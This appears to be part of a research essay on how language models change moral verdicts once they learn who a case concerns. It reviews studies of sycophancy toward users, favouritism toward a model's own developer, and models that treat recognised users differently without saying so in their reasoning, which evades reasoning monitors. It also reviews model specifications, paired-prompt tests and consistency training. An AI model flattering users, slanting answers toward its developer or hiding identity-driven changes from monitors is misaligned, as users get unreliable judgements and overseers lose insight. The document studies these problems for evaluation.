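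Correcting a number is harder. Suppose Anthropic had added 2.4 points, the average gap, to every forecast that Opus 4.6 made about the AI bubble for someone investing in Anthropic. This would have left a bias of about 1 point with the formal wording and created a bias of 2.3 points against Anthropic with the plain wording, where the gap was only 0.1 points. Betley and colleagues point out that training the bias away is also difficult, because a single answer does not show whether it is biased and many of the questions have no known correct answer.

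### Being too hard on the developer

A developer that wants to look impartial may train its model to be harsher on the developer than on anyone else. Gemini's pessimism about Google in two of Betley and colleagues' tasks could result from this, though the researchers do not claim that it does. At least in AI Bubble, Gemini's reasoning about Google's business offers another explanation. Finke and Casper found no clear bias against Google. One of their three Google models, Gemma 4 31B, scored slightly below zero, but with 21 models, about one such result could easily occur by chance.

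Even a small tilt against the developer would be favouritism, and it could hurt users. A customer might throw away a safe product, or an engineer might turn down a good job. Some people might still welcome the tilt as a safety margin against bias in the company's favour, since companies have far more reason to flatter themselves than to attack themselves.

Overcorrection is especially misleading when the model also discloses who built it. Suppose the developer deserves a blame rating of 6 out of 10 for its six-week wait. The model gives a 7 to show its independence, then discloses that the developer built it. A careful user assumes the model was a point too lenient and concludes that the right rating is 8. If the model had given a 6, the same user would have settled on 7, which is still too high but closer. A developer that has measured its model's bias can help by publishing the size and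 direction, so that users know whether to adjust for it.

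## When the person in the story is the user

Sometimes the person in the story is the user, who, unlike the model's developer, is there to read the answer. After the model judges an unnamed woman's conduct, the user may write "that was me" or "that was my sister". The model may then tell the user what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

Many studies of sycophancy have looked at whether models give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition. It counts a model as socially sycophantic if it protects the user's self-image too much, for example by validating the user's feelings, hinting when the user needs clear advice, or accepting a doubtful description of the situation. The paper uses the term "moral sycophancy" for taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

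### What may change after "that was me"

Caring and sycophantic answers can both be kind, but the model changes its judgement only in the sycophantic one. In a caring answer, it changes how it words the judgement and what help it offers.

Suppose a user asks about a mother who secretly read her teenage son's diary. The model answers that this was wrong unless she had reason to fear for his safety. The user then writes that she is the mother and did it last night. The model can now be gentler and ask whether she and her son are all right. It can also ask why she opened the diary, which only she can answer, and help her decide what to say to him. But its judgment stays the same, including the exception. If she replies that she had seen cuts on his arm, the exception applies, and the model can tell her so, just as it would have said about any mother in her position.

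If the mother is the user's sister, the user may not know why she opened the diary, so the model has less information to judge her by. The user may also be angry with her, and a model that becomes harsher about her to please the user is sycophantic too.

People may hide that a story is about them because they want an honest opinion. If the model softens its verdict once they reveal this, they can't tell which answer to believe.

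The rule is hardest to follow when someone confesses to serious wrongdoing. Suppose a user describes a driver who knocked a cyclist off her bike at night and drove away, and the model says leaving her there was seriously wrong. He then writes, "That was me, an hour ago." The cyclist may still be lying in the road, so the model should first tell him to call an ambulance and give her location. It can then suggest that he speak to a lawyer and, if he sounds desperate, ask whether he is thinking of harming himself. It doesn't need to repeat its judgment while he is calling for help. But if he later asks whether driving away was really so bad, the model should still say yes. Panic may reduce his blame, but it would reduce an unnamed driver's blame by the same amount.

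Other users blame themselves unfairly. Suppose a user describes a man whose father went to bed with a headache and died of a stroke that night. The model says the son did nothing wrong, because he had no way of knowing. The user then writes that he is the son and that he killed his father. The model should tell him, more warmly than before, that he was not to blame, and ask whether anyone is with him. If he adds that his father had asked twice to go to hospital, the model can no longer say he had no warning. It can still tell him that misjudging a headache is very different from killing someone.

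Contradicting a user therefore doesn't prove that a model is honest. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that he didn't. Telling the grieving son "You did nothing wrong" would be true, but telling the driver the same thing would be sycophantic. One can distinguish the two cases by asking whether the model would say the same about a stranger who had done the same thing.

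### What sycophancy does to a quarrel

The same study tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer of every post. On average, the models told 51% of the writers that they were not at fault.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had blamed the writer, and read an answer that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who got sycophantic answers rated themselves as more in the right than people who got franker ones, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways,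 by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Part of each gap may come from the franker answers making people more apologetic.

Much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never get an apology. The participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, so a developer that trains models on users' ratings may reward sycophancy without meaning to.

### The same conflict from both sides

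A model that clears someone the forum blamed may have different standards. To rule this out, *ELEPHANT* presented each conflict from both sides. It took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. The models had to label each narrator as either at fault or not.

On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%.

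Two features of the test may have raised these rates. With only two labels, a model that judges that neither person did much wrong has to clear both. The rewriting was also unreliable. Alexis Wang found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

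Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user seemed to be asking about somebody else. This is close to the reverse of a reveal. The table shows how often each model cleared both people in a conflict and how often it validated both people's feelings.

| Model | Cleared both, first person | Cleared both, third person | Validated both, first person | Validated both, third person |
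|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 64% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The third-person versions got much less sympathy but almost the same verdicts. This suggests that the models cleared both people mainly because each story favoured its narrator or because the models were lenient with everyone, and less because the narrator was the user. So the both-sides test shows that a model's verdict depends on whose version it gets, but it does not isolate the effect of "that was me".

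These models are now old, and most studies test models through the API instead of the apps that the public uses. Klem and Peters repeated the test in spring 2026 on newer models in both settings, using 1,000 of the pairs (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash cleared both narrators in 11% of pairs through the API and 21% in the app. The figures were 22% and 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 20% and 45% for ChatGPT-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was lower in the app, at 43% compared with 82% through the API.

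Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the differences, though the apps' system prompts are one possibility. Their pairs came from the same set that Wang criticised, so all the rates may be somewhat too high. This problem would not explain the gaps between the two settings, because both used identical posts. A developer that tests only the programmers' interface may therefore underestimate how often its app tells both people in a quarrel that they are right.

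### How the wording of a story and a question moves the verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (March 2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether models judge what happened or how someone tells it. They took 2,939 posts from the same forum and made 11 edited versions of each that kept the central conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault.

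Trivial edits, such as a mention of the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than the 8% or so that changed when the models judged the same post again. Rewriting the story in the third person changed 27.3%, but a first-person rewrite that removed the references to Reddit changed 21.3%, even though the narrator was still the person asking. Grammatical person may therefore explain only a small part of the effect, so the third-person result is weaker evidence than it seems that models judge a narrator differently from a stranger. Both rewrites also came with differently worded instructions and labels, which can change verdicts by themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva add that a new point of view can subtly change how deliberate an act seems.

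The format of the question had an even larger effect. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and giving the model only the story, with no instruction to judge, changed 55%. In a sample of 1,200 stories, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a label first, and in 9.2% when they got only the story. The program that sorted these free-form answers labeled them "no verdict" more often than human readers did, so the real drop may be smaller. But people rarely give a chatbot a list of labels, so the free-form answers are closer to what users see.

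The models blamed narrators more often when they defended themselves. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. Across all the stories, such a sentence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A sentence about other people blaming the narrator raised it by 4.3 points.

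In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) also found that some models judged narrators more harshly than people did. They chose 131 conflicts on which human judges had split evenly and asked models to score who was to blame, from 1 (the author) to 5 (the others). GPT-4o averaged 2.86, slightly against the author. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also leaned against the author, but Qwen3 did not. The question referred to "the author", so the models may have treated the author as a stranger rather than the user. That could partly explain why this result differs from the finding that models cleared 51% of blamed writers when answering them directly.

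Pronouns and gender can affect a model's judgement of even a single sentence. For *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (March 2026), Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo wrote 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard," varying the pronouns, names and genders. Nine models then labelled all 14,850 versions fair or unfair.

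The models usually called third-person sentences fair most often, then first-person ones, then second-person ones. Grok 4 Fast was 5 points more likely to call a sentence fair if it used "he", "she" or "they" instead of "I", and 7 points less likely if it used "you" instead of "I". The models were thus usually more likely to call "she deserves a raise" fair than "I deserve a raise", the opposite of what favouritism toward the user would produce. All nine models called sentences about women fair more often than sentences about men, by 2 to 14 points, and most favoured non-binary people over both. Fernandes and colleagues suspect the training text is the cause but did not test this.

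These were one-line claims about what someone deserves, so the numbers may not apply to a long account of a quarrel. The numbers still give testers a reason to keep gender fixed. Changing "a driver" to "my sister" reveals both a family tie and the driver's sex, and either could change the answer.

### How much a one-sided story can justify

There is one good reason to treat a first-person story differently: people tell their own side. We can calculate the effect with Bayes' rule.

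Suppose a user describes a shouting match between two brothers and says the younger one started it. Before hearing the story, the model assigns each brother a 50% chance of having started it. If the user is a bystander who is right about such things 90% of the time, the model can raise the younger brother's chance to 90%.

The user then reveals that he is the older brother. Suppose people in his position blame the other person 95% of the time when the other person did start it, and 50% of the time when they started it themselves. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, so the model should now be only about 66% sure. If the older brother deserves a blame rating of 3 out of 10 when the younger one started it and 7 when he started it himself, his expected blame rises:

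0.90 × 3 + 0.10 × 7 = 3.4 before the reveal

0.66 × 3 + 0.34 × 7 = 4.4 after it

Now suppose the user had said that the older brother started it, and then admitted to being that brother. Under the same assumptions, people say they started it 50% of the time when they did and 5% of the time when they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the model should be 91% sure that the older brother started it, instead of 90%, and the expected blame stays at about 6.6.

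The objection can therefore justify assigning the user about one more point of blame when the story favours him, and almost no change when it doesn't. It doesn't support the leniency of sycophantic models. Expected blame should fall only if the user tends to accuse himself falsely. If people like him say "I started it" 95% of the time when it is true and 50% of the time when it is not, his expected blame falls from 6.6 to 5.6. The model would need evidence that he does this, such as details in the story that don't fit his self-accusation.

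Even the one-point increase is often too large. Many people who ask about "two brothers" are one of them, so a careful model allows for this in its first answer and has less to change when the user says he is one of the brothers. The conditional verdict does not change, because it already applies only if the younger brother started it. The model can tell the user that it has heard only one side and ask how his brother would describe the argument.

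By this reasoning, the models' judgments in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed in a defensible direction when narrators defended themselves. But "I don't think I did anything wrong" adds no fact about what happened, so it should count for very little. The models' response to self-criticism is more worrying. The researchers added guilt, admissions of a habit or other people's criticism to the stories. When this changed whether the models blamed the narrator, they began blaming the narrator 1,931 times and stopped 601 times. An admitted habit may matter, but guilt alone is weak evidence, especially from someone like the grieving son.

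### When the model recognises the person asking

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the user, even when the question has nothing to do with them. In 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with Claude Code, which can include the user's account email address in the text the model reads. They used 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, the model did four tasks of 100 items each: predicting its own choices in dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers, and responding to requests that might be harmful.

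Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The differences were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence was 5 points lower, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to treat them as suspicious.

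A judge model found that the models' reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The Claude models showed only summaries of their reasoning, so the full reasoning may mention it more often. In a wider test of 24 models, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The newest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would miss most of these changes in most of the newest models.

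The study varied who was asking, but not who the case was about. A user who writes "that was me" is both the asker and the subject, but none of the four tasks asked for a verdict on the user's own conduct, so the study does not show whether a recognised user gets a softer verdict. To test this, a recognised person and an unknown one could each describe the same act, first as a stranger's and then as their own. If the verdict softens after "that was me" only for the recognised person, the model is favouring that person rather than users in general.

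Tests with invented people can miss both effects, because an invented subject has no reputation that could change the answer and the model cannot recognise an invented user. Such tests can still detect bias based on the race or sex that a name suggests, as the experiments on users' names did. But a model could pass all of them and still treat a famous user's confession more gently than anyone else's.

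## Which invariances to write into a specification, and how to check them

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both contain rules that bear on how a model should respond after it learns who a hypothetical is about. The companies wrote most of these rules for other problems, such as discrimination or pushy selling, so the rules settle some cases clearly and leave others to the model's judgement.

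### How OpenAI's rules apply to a reveal

The latest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated October 29, 2026, arranges its guidance under five values. Models should follow what people actually intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, leave people in charge of their own choices, and show care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The October 2025 edition is still useful for its worked examples, many of which pair a good answer with a bad one.

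The example closest to a name swap comes under the rule "Uphold fairness". OpenAI (2025) describes a user who asks the model to score Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem out of 5. The model gives it a 5, and the user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The model should give another 5, and a 4.5 would break the rule. The rule has root authority, the Spec's highest level, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

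The rule requires the same reasoning and standards in similar situations, which is broad enough to cover companies as well as students. But its specific ban on showing preference mentions only demographic details and protected traits, and being the model's developer is neither. The proof is also an easy case, because everything needed to mark it is on the page. A user's story about a six-week wait leaves out details, but the example doesn't cover what a model may infer about them from the name.

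OpenAI's rules also bar a model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. If a user asks for a critique of OpenAI's decision to keep some models closed, the model should write one. The model also may not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or omission.

These rules would catch a model that refused to criticise its developer. They fit less well when a model's forecast or choice of research papers favours its developer, because the model may have no motive for this. A rule about favouritism should therefore apply to the difference between the answers, whatever caused it. Otherwise a tester would have to establish the model's motive, and its written reasoning is a poor guide to that.

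By default, OpenAI's models should set out the main views on contested moral questions without taking a side, and answer plainly when one side has no serious case. A question about the six-week wait could be treated either way, which leaves room for favouritism. A model might call the wait wrong when the company is unnamed, but call the question complicated when the company is OpenAI. The company's name must not affect whether the model gives a verdict or which verdict it gives.

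OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users can change a model's tone through hints, but that only explicit instructions should override truthfulness and objectivity. Adding a name is not an instruction to judge differently. A user who wants the best defence of a company can ask for one, and she will then know that the answer is one-sided.

The Spec is clearer when a user reveals an intention. OpenAI allows a model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, since that is only geometry. The model must refuse the same calculation if the user says he is building the bomb and wants to know how much explosive to buy. By the same logic, it should refuse to find the landlord's home address for tenants who want to frighten him.

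Privacy depends partly on role. A model should give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. It may also reorganise private information that the user supplies, such as the phone numbers in an alumni directory. A woman applying for a protection order can therefore have the model fill in the details she has about her husband. In another example, which resembles "that was me", a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The model should be sympathetic, but it must not assure him that she will.

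The new edition adds guidance on context and memories. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, considers this its most interesting part for teams that use ChatGPT's memory or build their own agents. Memory can reveal who a case is about even when the user doesn't say. Suppose ChatGPT has stored that a user works for Pellworth, the invented kettle maker, and she asks about "a company" that kept quiet about a faulty kettle. The model may infer that she means Pellworth.

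According to Mowshowitz, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. A model can silently apply a memory that a user likes short answers. If a memory changes what the model believes about the case, the model should tell her, because she may be asking about a different company from the one the model assumed, and she can't correct an assumption she doesn't know about.

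### Harm to the developer

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more direct about the model's own developer. It asks Claude to be as candid and even-handed about Anthropic's conduct, products and policy positions as about anything else. If Claude would normally help with a critical news story, it should help in the same way when the story would hurt Anthropic. A journalist who names Anthropic halfway through a conversation should therefore get as much help as one who names a rival.

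The constitution also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour can cause Anthropic. Similarly, the overview of OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes the goal of protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI says the overview is not a direct instruction to the model but should help resolve ambiguities in the rules. A model could easily treat an awkward question about OpenAI as such an ambiguity.

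A duty to avoid reputational harm, taken literally, conflicts with impartial judgement, because an accurate account of a scandal harms the reputation of whoever caused it. The model can mostly resolve this conflict by asking where the harm comes from. If Claude invents a fraud conviction for the head of a rival company, he may sue Anthropic, and newspapers may report the error. That harm comes from a false accusation by Anthropic's product, which is a reason for Claude to be accurate about everybody. If Claude correctly explains that Anthropic took six weeks to report a fault, any harm comes from the delay, and Claude should give that harm no weight.

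Replacing the developer with a rival in the story separates the two kinds of harm. The invented conviction would hurt Anthropic whichever executive it was about, but the account of the delay would not hurt Anthropic if a rival had been responsible. Harm that disappears after the swap comes only from people learning something bad about the developer.

Fear of lawsuits is an especially weak reason for a model to treat its own developer gently. A developer is unlikely to sue itself over what its chatbot says about it, so the legal risk is greater when the model discusses other companies. A chatbot's remarks about its developer can appear in someone else's lawsuit, as they did in Starbuck's case against Google, but accuracy is again the way to avoid that.

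Confidential information is a harder case because Claude may have confidential instructions from Anthropic and has none from OpenAI, so it will sometimes withhold more about Anthropic. This is fair if Claude does the same for any business that gives it confidential instructions. It would be unfair for Claude to cite confidentiality about something already in the newspapers after freely discussing the same matter when it concerned OpenAI.

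Anthropic lets Claude decide how to weigh these harms against candour. It could make the decision easier by adding one sentence instructing the model to ignore any harm that consists of people learning a true and relevant fact about its developer.

### The same rule can give different answers

A model that withholds a shopkeeper's old debts but discusses a minister's unpaid contributions has given two different answers. It may still have followed one rule, which is to disclose more about people in public office when the information bears on that office. Specifications therefore need two kinds of invariance. Let a(n) be the model's answer when the case is about someone named n, and let x(n) be the features of that person which the rule counts as relevant. An invariance of the answer requires

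a(n) = a(n′) for any two names n and n′

An invariance of the rule requires less:

a(n) = a(n′) whenever x(n) = x(n′)

The weaker requirement lets a name affect the answer only through the listed features, so it doesn't protect against a bad list. If "built the model" counts as a relevant feature, a model can apply a separate rule to its developer and still satisfy the equation. A specification should therefore publish the list. For privacy, the features in the symmetry condition (public role, sensitivity and possible harm) are a good start. Ties to the developer should affect only whether the model discloses those ties.

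An exercise in Anthropic's constitution helps with rules of this kind. Claude is meant to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message, and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. The same exercise works for the people a case is about. A model asked about one accountant's health can imagine the same question about a thousand accountants and settle on a single answer.

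A developer can check such a rule with two models. The first reads the full case and writes down only the listed features, such as "elected official, asked about a contract she awarded, no sign of danger to her". The second gets only this description, without the name, and decides how much to disclose. If the ordinary model, given the full case with the name, discloses less, something outside the list has probably influenced it. The method fails if the first model slants its description, so people should compare a sample of the descriptions with the original cases.

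### A graded list

The parts of an answer need different degrees of invariance.

| Part of the answer | Invariance | What may still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | Strict | Nothing about the name itself |
| Conditional verdict | Strict | A correction that also applies to the unnamed case |
| Probability of what happened | Equal for equal evidence | Evidence that the model can state |
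| Caution about claims, privacy and refusals | Same rule for everyone | The features on a published list |
| Tone | None | The user's wishes and circumstances |

**Standards.** The model should hold a company to the same standard after learning its name, because a judgement is of little use to someone who cannot tell whether the next company would face the same standard. This holds even when the name determines which laws apply. Suppose the user names a firm that sells only in a country where makers have ten days to report a dangerous fault. The name gives the model a deadline to apply, but the standard is still that a company should obey the safety laws where it sells. The model should apply the ten days to every other firm selling there. The user could also have stipulated the country without naming anyone.

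**Conditional verdicts.** A conditional verdict makes no claim about a real person, so defamation, privacy and new evidence give no reason to change it. Learning who the story is about can still show that the model misunderstood it. Suppose the user names a maker of video games, and the "defect" turns out to be a scoring error. A model that answered "Yes, that was wrong" would have to take it back, but the answer "If the fault could hurt people, the wait was wrong" could stand because its condition doesn't apply. This is a good reason to make models state their conditions in the first answer.

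When a company's name changes a model's probability estimate, a tester can check how much of the change the evidence explains. Requiring equal probabilities for every name would force the model to ignore evidence, since two companies rarely have identical records. Suppose the model raises its estimate of the chance of a deliberate delay from 20% to 60% when the user names a rival of its developer. That multiplies the odds by 6. If the model cites a court record that justifies a factor of 3, a factor of 2 is unexplained. The tester can repeat the calculation for the developer and several other companies, and the unexplained factor should be close to 1 for all of them. If it is 2 for rivals and one half for the developer, the model is favouring its developer, even if each estimate looks sensible alone.

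The best counterexample to requiring a stated reason is an impression that is accurate but hard to explain. A model trained on thousands of customer reviews may have picked up a real difference between two firms without being able to point to one decisive fact, and the requirement would discard that information. Testers can check whether such impressions are reliable by comparing them with outcomes, such as later findings by regulators. Where nobody can check the outcome, the model should favor evidence that the user can inspect.

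**Caution, privacy and refusals.** People differ in how badly a mistake or a disclosure could hurt them, so giving the same answer about everyone would often be careless toward someone. For example, two nurses may have the same job and no public role, but one is hiding from a violent former husband. A rule based only on public role would treat them alike, so the list must include danger. The developer may benefit from this too. If strangers have threatened its chief executive, the model can be more careful about his movements, as long as it is equally careful about any other executive who has received such threats.

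A grieving son and an angry customer need answers in different tones, so a specification that fixed the tone would make the model worse at answering both. OpenAI already lets users change tone implicitly. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's latest Spec also drops most of the old style rules. Warmth, length and formality can vary, but words that carry a judgement are part of the verdict and should follow the strict rule. For example, calling a rival's silence a "cover-up" and the developer's silence a "lapse" describes the same conduct as two different offences.

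A specification also has to define who may override these rules. A user should be able to request a one-sided case for or against a company. A kettle maker may want its help desk to talk mainly about kettles. The model's developer should have less freedom than either, because users of its chatbot expect the chatbot's own view and cannot see the system prompt. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in products such as ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Such a promise would rule out an instruction like the one that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk.

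The list could fit into a short passage:

> When you learn who a case is about, keep the standard you applied and your judgement on the stated facts. If you change your estimate of what happened, give the evidence. Be as careful about this person as you would be about anyone in the same position. If the case is about the company that built you, mention the connection and change nothing else because of it.

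The passage should include a difficult example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have answers that several rules would produce anyway, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. An example in which the model flatly refuses to criticise its developer would have this fault. In a better example, the user would reveal after a harsh verdict that the company is the model's developer, and the model would have true information that partly excuses the delay. A good answer would keep the verdict on the original facts, state the new fact with its source, and explain how far it would excuse any company. A bad answer would state the same fact but use it to withdraw the verdict altogether.

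### Testing with paired prompts

Adopting a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, as *SpecEval* (2025) points out. *SpecEval* automatically tests whether 16 models follow their developers' published specifications. OpenAI's own suite, Model Spec Evals, is designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples.

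Such tests suit rules that a model can break in a single answer, such as a ban on giving out home addresses. A tester can usually detect favouritism only by comparing answers.

Anthropic has used pairs of prompts to test a related requirement. Under its constitution, Claude should serve people across political divides, as a judge, mediator or civil servant does, and give balanced information on contested questions. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides. One might ask why the Democratic approach to healthcare is superior, and the other why the Republican approach is.

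Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The main one, even-handedness, was whether the model engaged with both requests equally well. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a list of slogans for the other would fail. The other two were whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused.

For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The gaps between the top four are too small to support a ranking, particularly since Anthropic designed the test and one of its models did the grading. All six models are now old, but Anthropic has continued to use the test on newer Claude models.

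The method depends on the two prompts deserving equal treatment. Political parties do not always have equally good evidence, and Anthropic's constitution warns against false balance. Suppose that in 10% of the pairs, one side's claim is plainly false. A model that corrected the falsehood each time might score only 90% for even-handedness, while a worse model that defended truth and falsehood with equal skill could score 100%. A tester has to remove such pairs or mark in advance how the answers should differ.

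Pairs about companies have this problem more often. A request for a critical article about "Anthropic's six-week delay" has no fair counterpart about OpenAI unless OpenAI also delayed. Otherwise, the model would have to invent a delay to write both articles equally well. Describing the conduct in the prompt and changing only the name avoids this, as long as the model accepts the description as a premise.

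### A check for reveals

A reveal has an order: the judgement comes first and the name afterwards. Anthropic's paired prompts cannot test this, because each prompt contains everything from the start. A fuller check would use the same case in several versions, each in a fresh conversation:

1. The company has no name.
2. It has an invented name.
3. It has a real name. The tester uses the developer, several rivals and a few firms from other industries that could have made the same product.
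4. It has no name at first. The model commits to a verdict and a blame rating, and only then does the user supply one of the names.

Suppose the case stipulates a deliberate delay and rules out every excuse, so that a company's record should make no difference. Average blame ratings from 0 to 10 might look like this:

| Company | Named from the start | Named after a committed answer |
|---|---|---|
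| No name | 7.0 | 7.0 (the committed answer) |
| Invented name | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Rival | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Developer | 5.9 | 6.7 |

Comparing the unnamed version with the invented name shows that having any name at all changes the rating by 0.1 points. The invented name and the rival get the same rating, so real companies do not get gentler treatment in general. The developer gets one point less than the rival when the user names it from the start. Testers should run the same test on other companies' models to show how much of that difference is specific to the developer's own model.

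When the model has already committed to an answer, the gap between the rival and the developer shrinks to 0.2 points. The earlier answer may be limiting the model's favouritism, and there is no earlier answer when a user mentions the developer in the first message. A tester who used only this version would conclude that the model is nearly impartial, and could miss favouritism that those users would see.

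A model can stick to its first answer because that answer is part of the text it is continuing, and its training rewards continuations that fit. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*. They asked models a question, gave them advice, and let them answer again with their first answer either visible or hidden. The models changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

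In a check for reveals, clinging to its first answer can make a model look more impartial than it is, while oversensitivity to contradiction can make it look less impartial, because the model may treat the second message as a hint that its answer was wrong. The tester needs a control in which the user's second message adds no name and only asks the model to confirm its rating. If the rating falls from 7.0 to 6.7 in the control too, the developer's name did not cause the fall.

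OpenAI's example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness when used as a test. The model marks both proofs in one conversation, so it may give Maria a 5 only because it has just given Mike one. The scores might differ in separate conversations. The example is still sound as a rule for the model, and OpenAI does not let a model's earlier messages override its principles. A model that realises its first verdict was wrong should therefore correct it for both the unnamed company and the named one.

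Another version tests for clinging in the opposite direction. The user names the developer at the start, gets a rating of 5.9, and then corrects the name to the rival's. If the rating stays near 5.9, the model is clinging to a lenient answer. If it jumps to 6.9, the user has seen the model change its standard, much as the farmer saw the lawyer do.

Detecting a small gap takes many answers. If ratings of the same version have a standard deviation of about 1 point, a test needs roughly 400 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points. Twenty wordings of each version, with 20 answers per wording, would provide that many and use more wordings than AI Bubble did.

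The tester should also score each part of the answer separately. A drop in the blame rating breaks a strict invariance, but adding a sentence such as "I have only your account of this" does not, as long as the model also adds it for the rival.

### Training a model to be consistent

If a model fails the check, its developer can try to train the inconsistency away. This is usually difficult because nobody knows the correct answer to many of the questions. Consistency training avoids this problem by using the model's own answer to a cleaner version of the question as the target.

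Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) developed such a method in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They asked a model a neutral question and kept its reasoning and answer. They then added a misleading feature to the question, such as the user's opinion about the right answer, and trained the model to respond as it had to the neutral version. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo against one kind of bias cut the rate of that biased reasoning by 86% on tasks outside the training. It also cut the rates for eight kinds of bias not used in training by an average of 37%.

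Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two forms of the idea in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. One trained the model to write the same output with and without the misleading text, as Chua and colleagues had done, and the other trained it to keep the same internal activations. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two worked about equally well against sycophancy. Training on outputs worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse.

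For a reveal, the neutral question would be the unnamed case, and the added feature would be the name. But a name often carries information that the model should use, unlike a user's opinion about a sum, which is never evidence of the answer. A model trained to give its whole unnamed answer to the named case would repeat "the company left its customers in the dark" about a real business and ignore a court's findings about that business. It might also help someone find a landlord's home as readily as it explains how people find addresses in general. Garg and colleagues trained software to ignore identity terms in harmless comments, and it came to ignore them in abusive ones as well.

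A developer can limit the damage by training only the part of the answer that should stay fixed. The model could write its conditional verdict first, under a separate heading, and the training would reward consistency only there. Training activations to be consistent is riskier, because a model whose internal state is the same for every company may lose information it needs for the rest of the answer.

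The training set also needs cases in which the answer should change. Some pairs would differ only in the name and call for the same verdict. Others would ask what probably happened, with only one of the two companies having a relevant record. A third kind would turn a general question into a request for help against a particular person. If the developer measures only the pairs that call for the same verdict, training will appear to succeed even if the model stops using evidence.

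Consistency training also copies mistakes. If the model's verdict on the unnamed company is too lenient, the training spreads that leniency to every name. People should review a sample of the verdicts on unnamed companies before using them as targets. They can also base the target on several answers to differently worded versions of the case, so that one odd answer does not become the standard.

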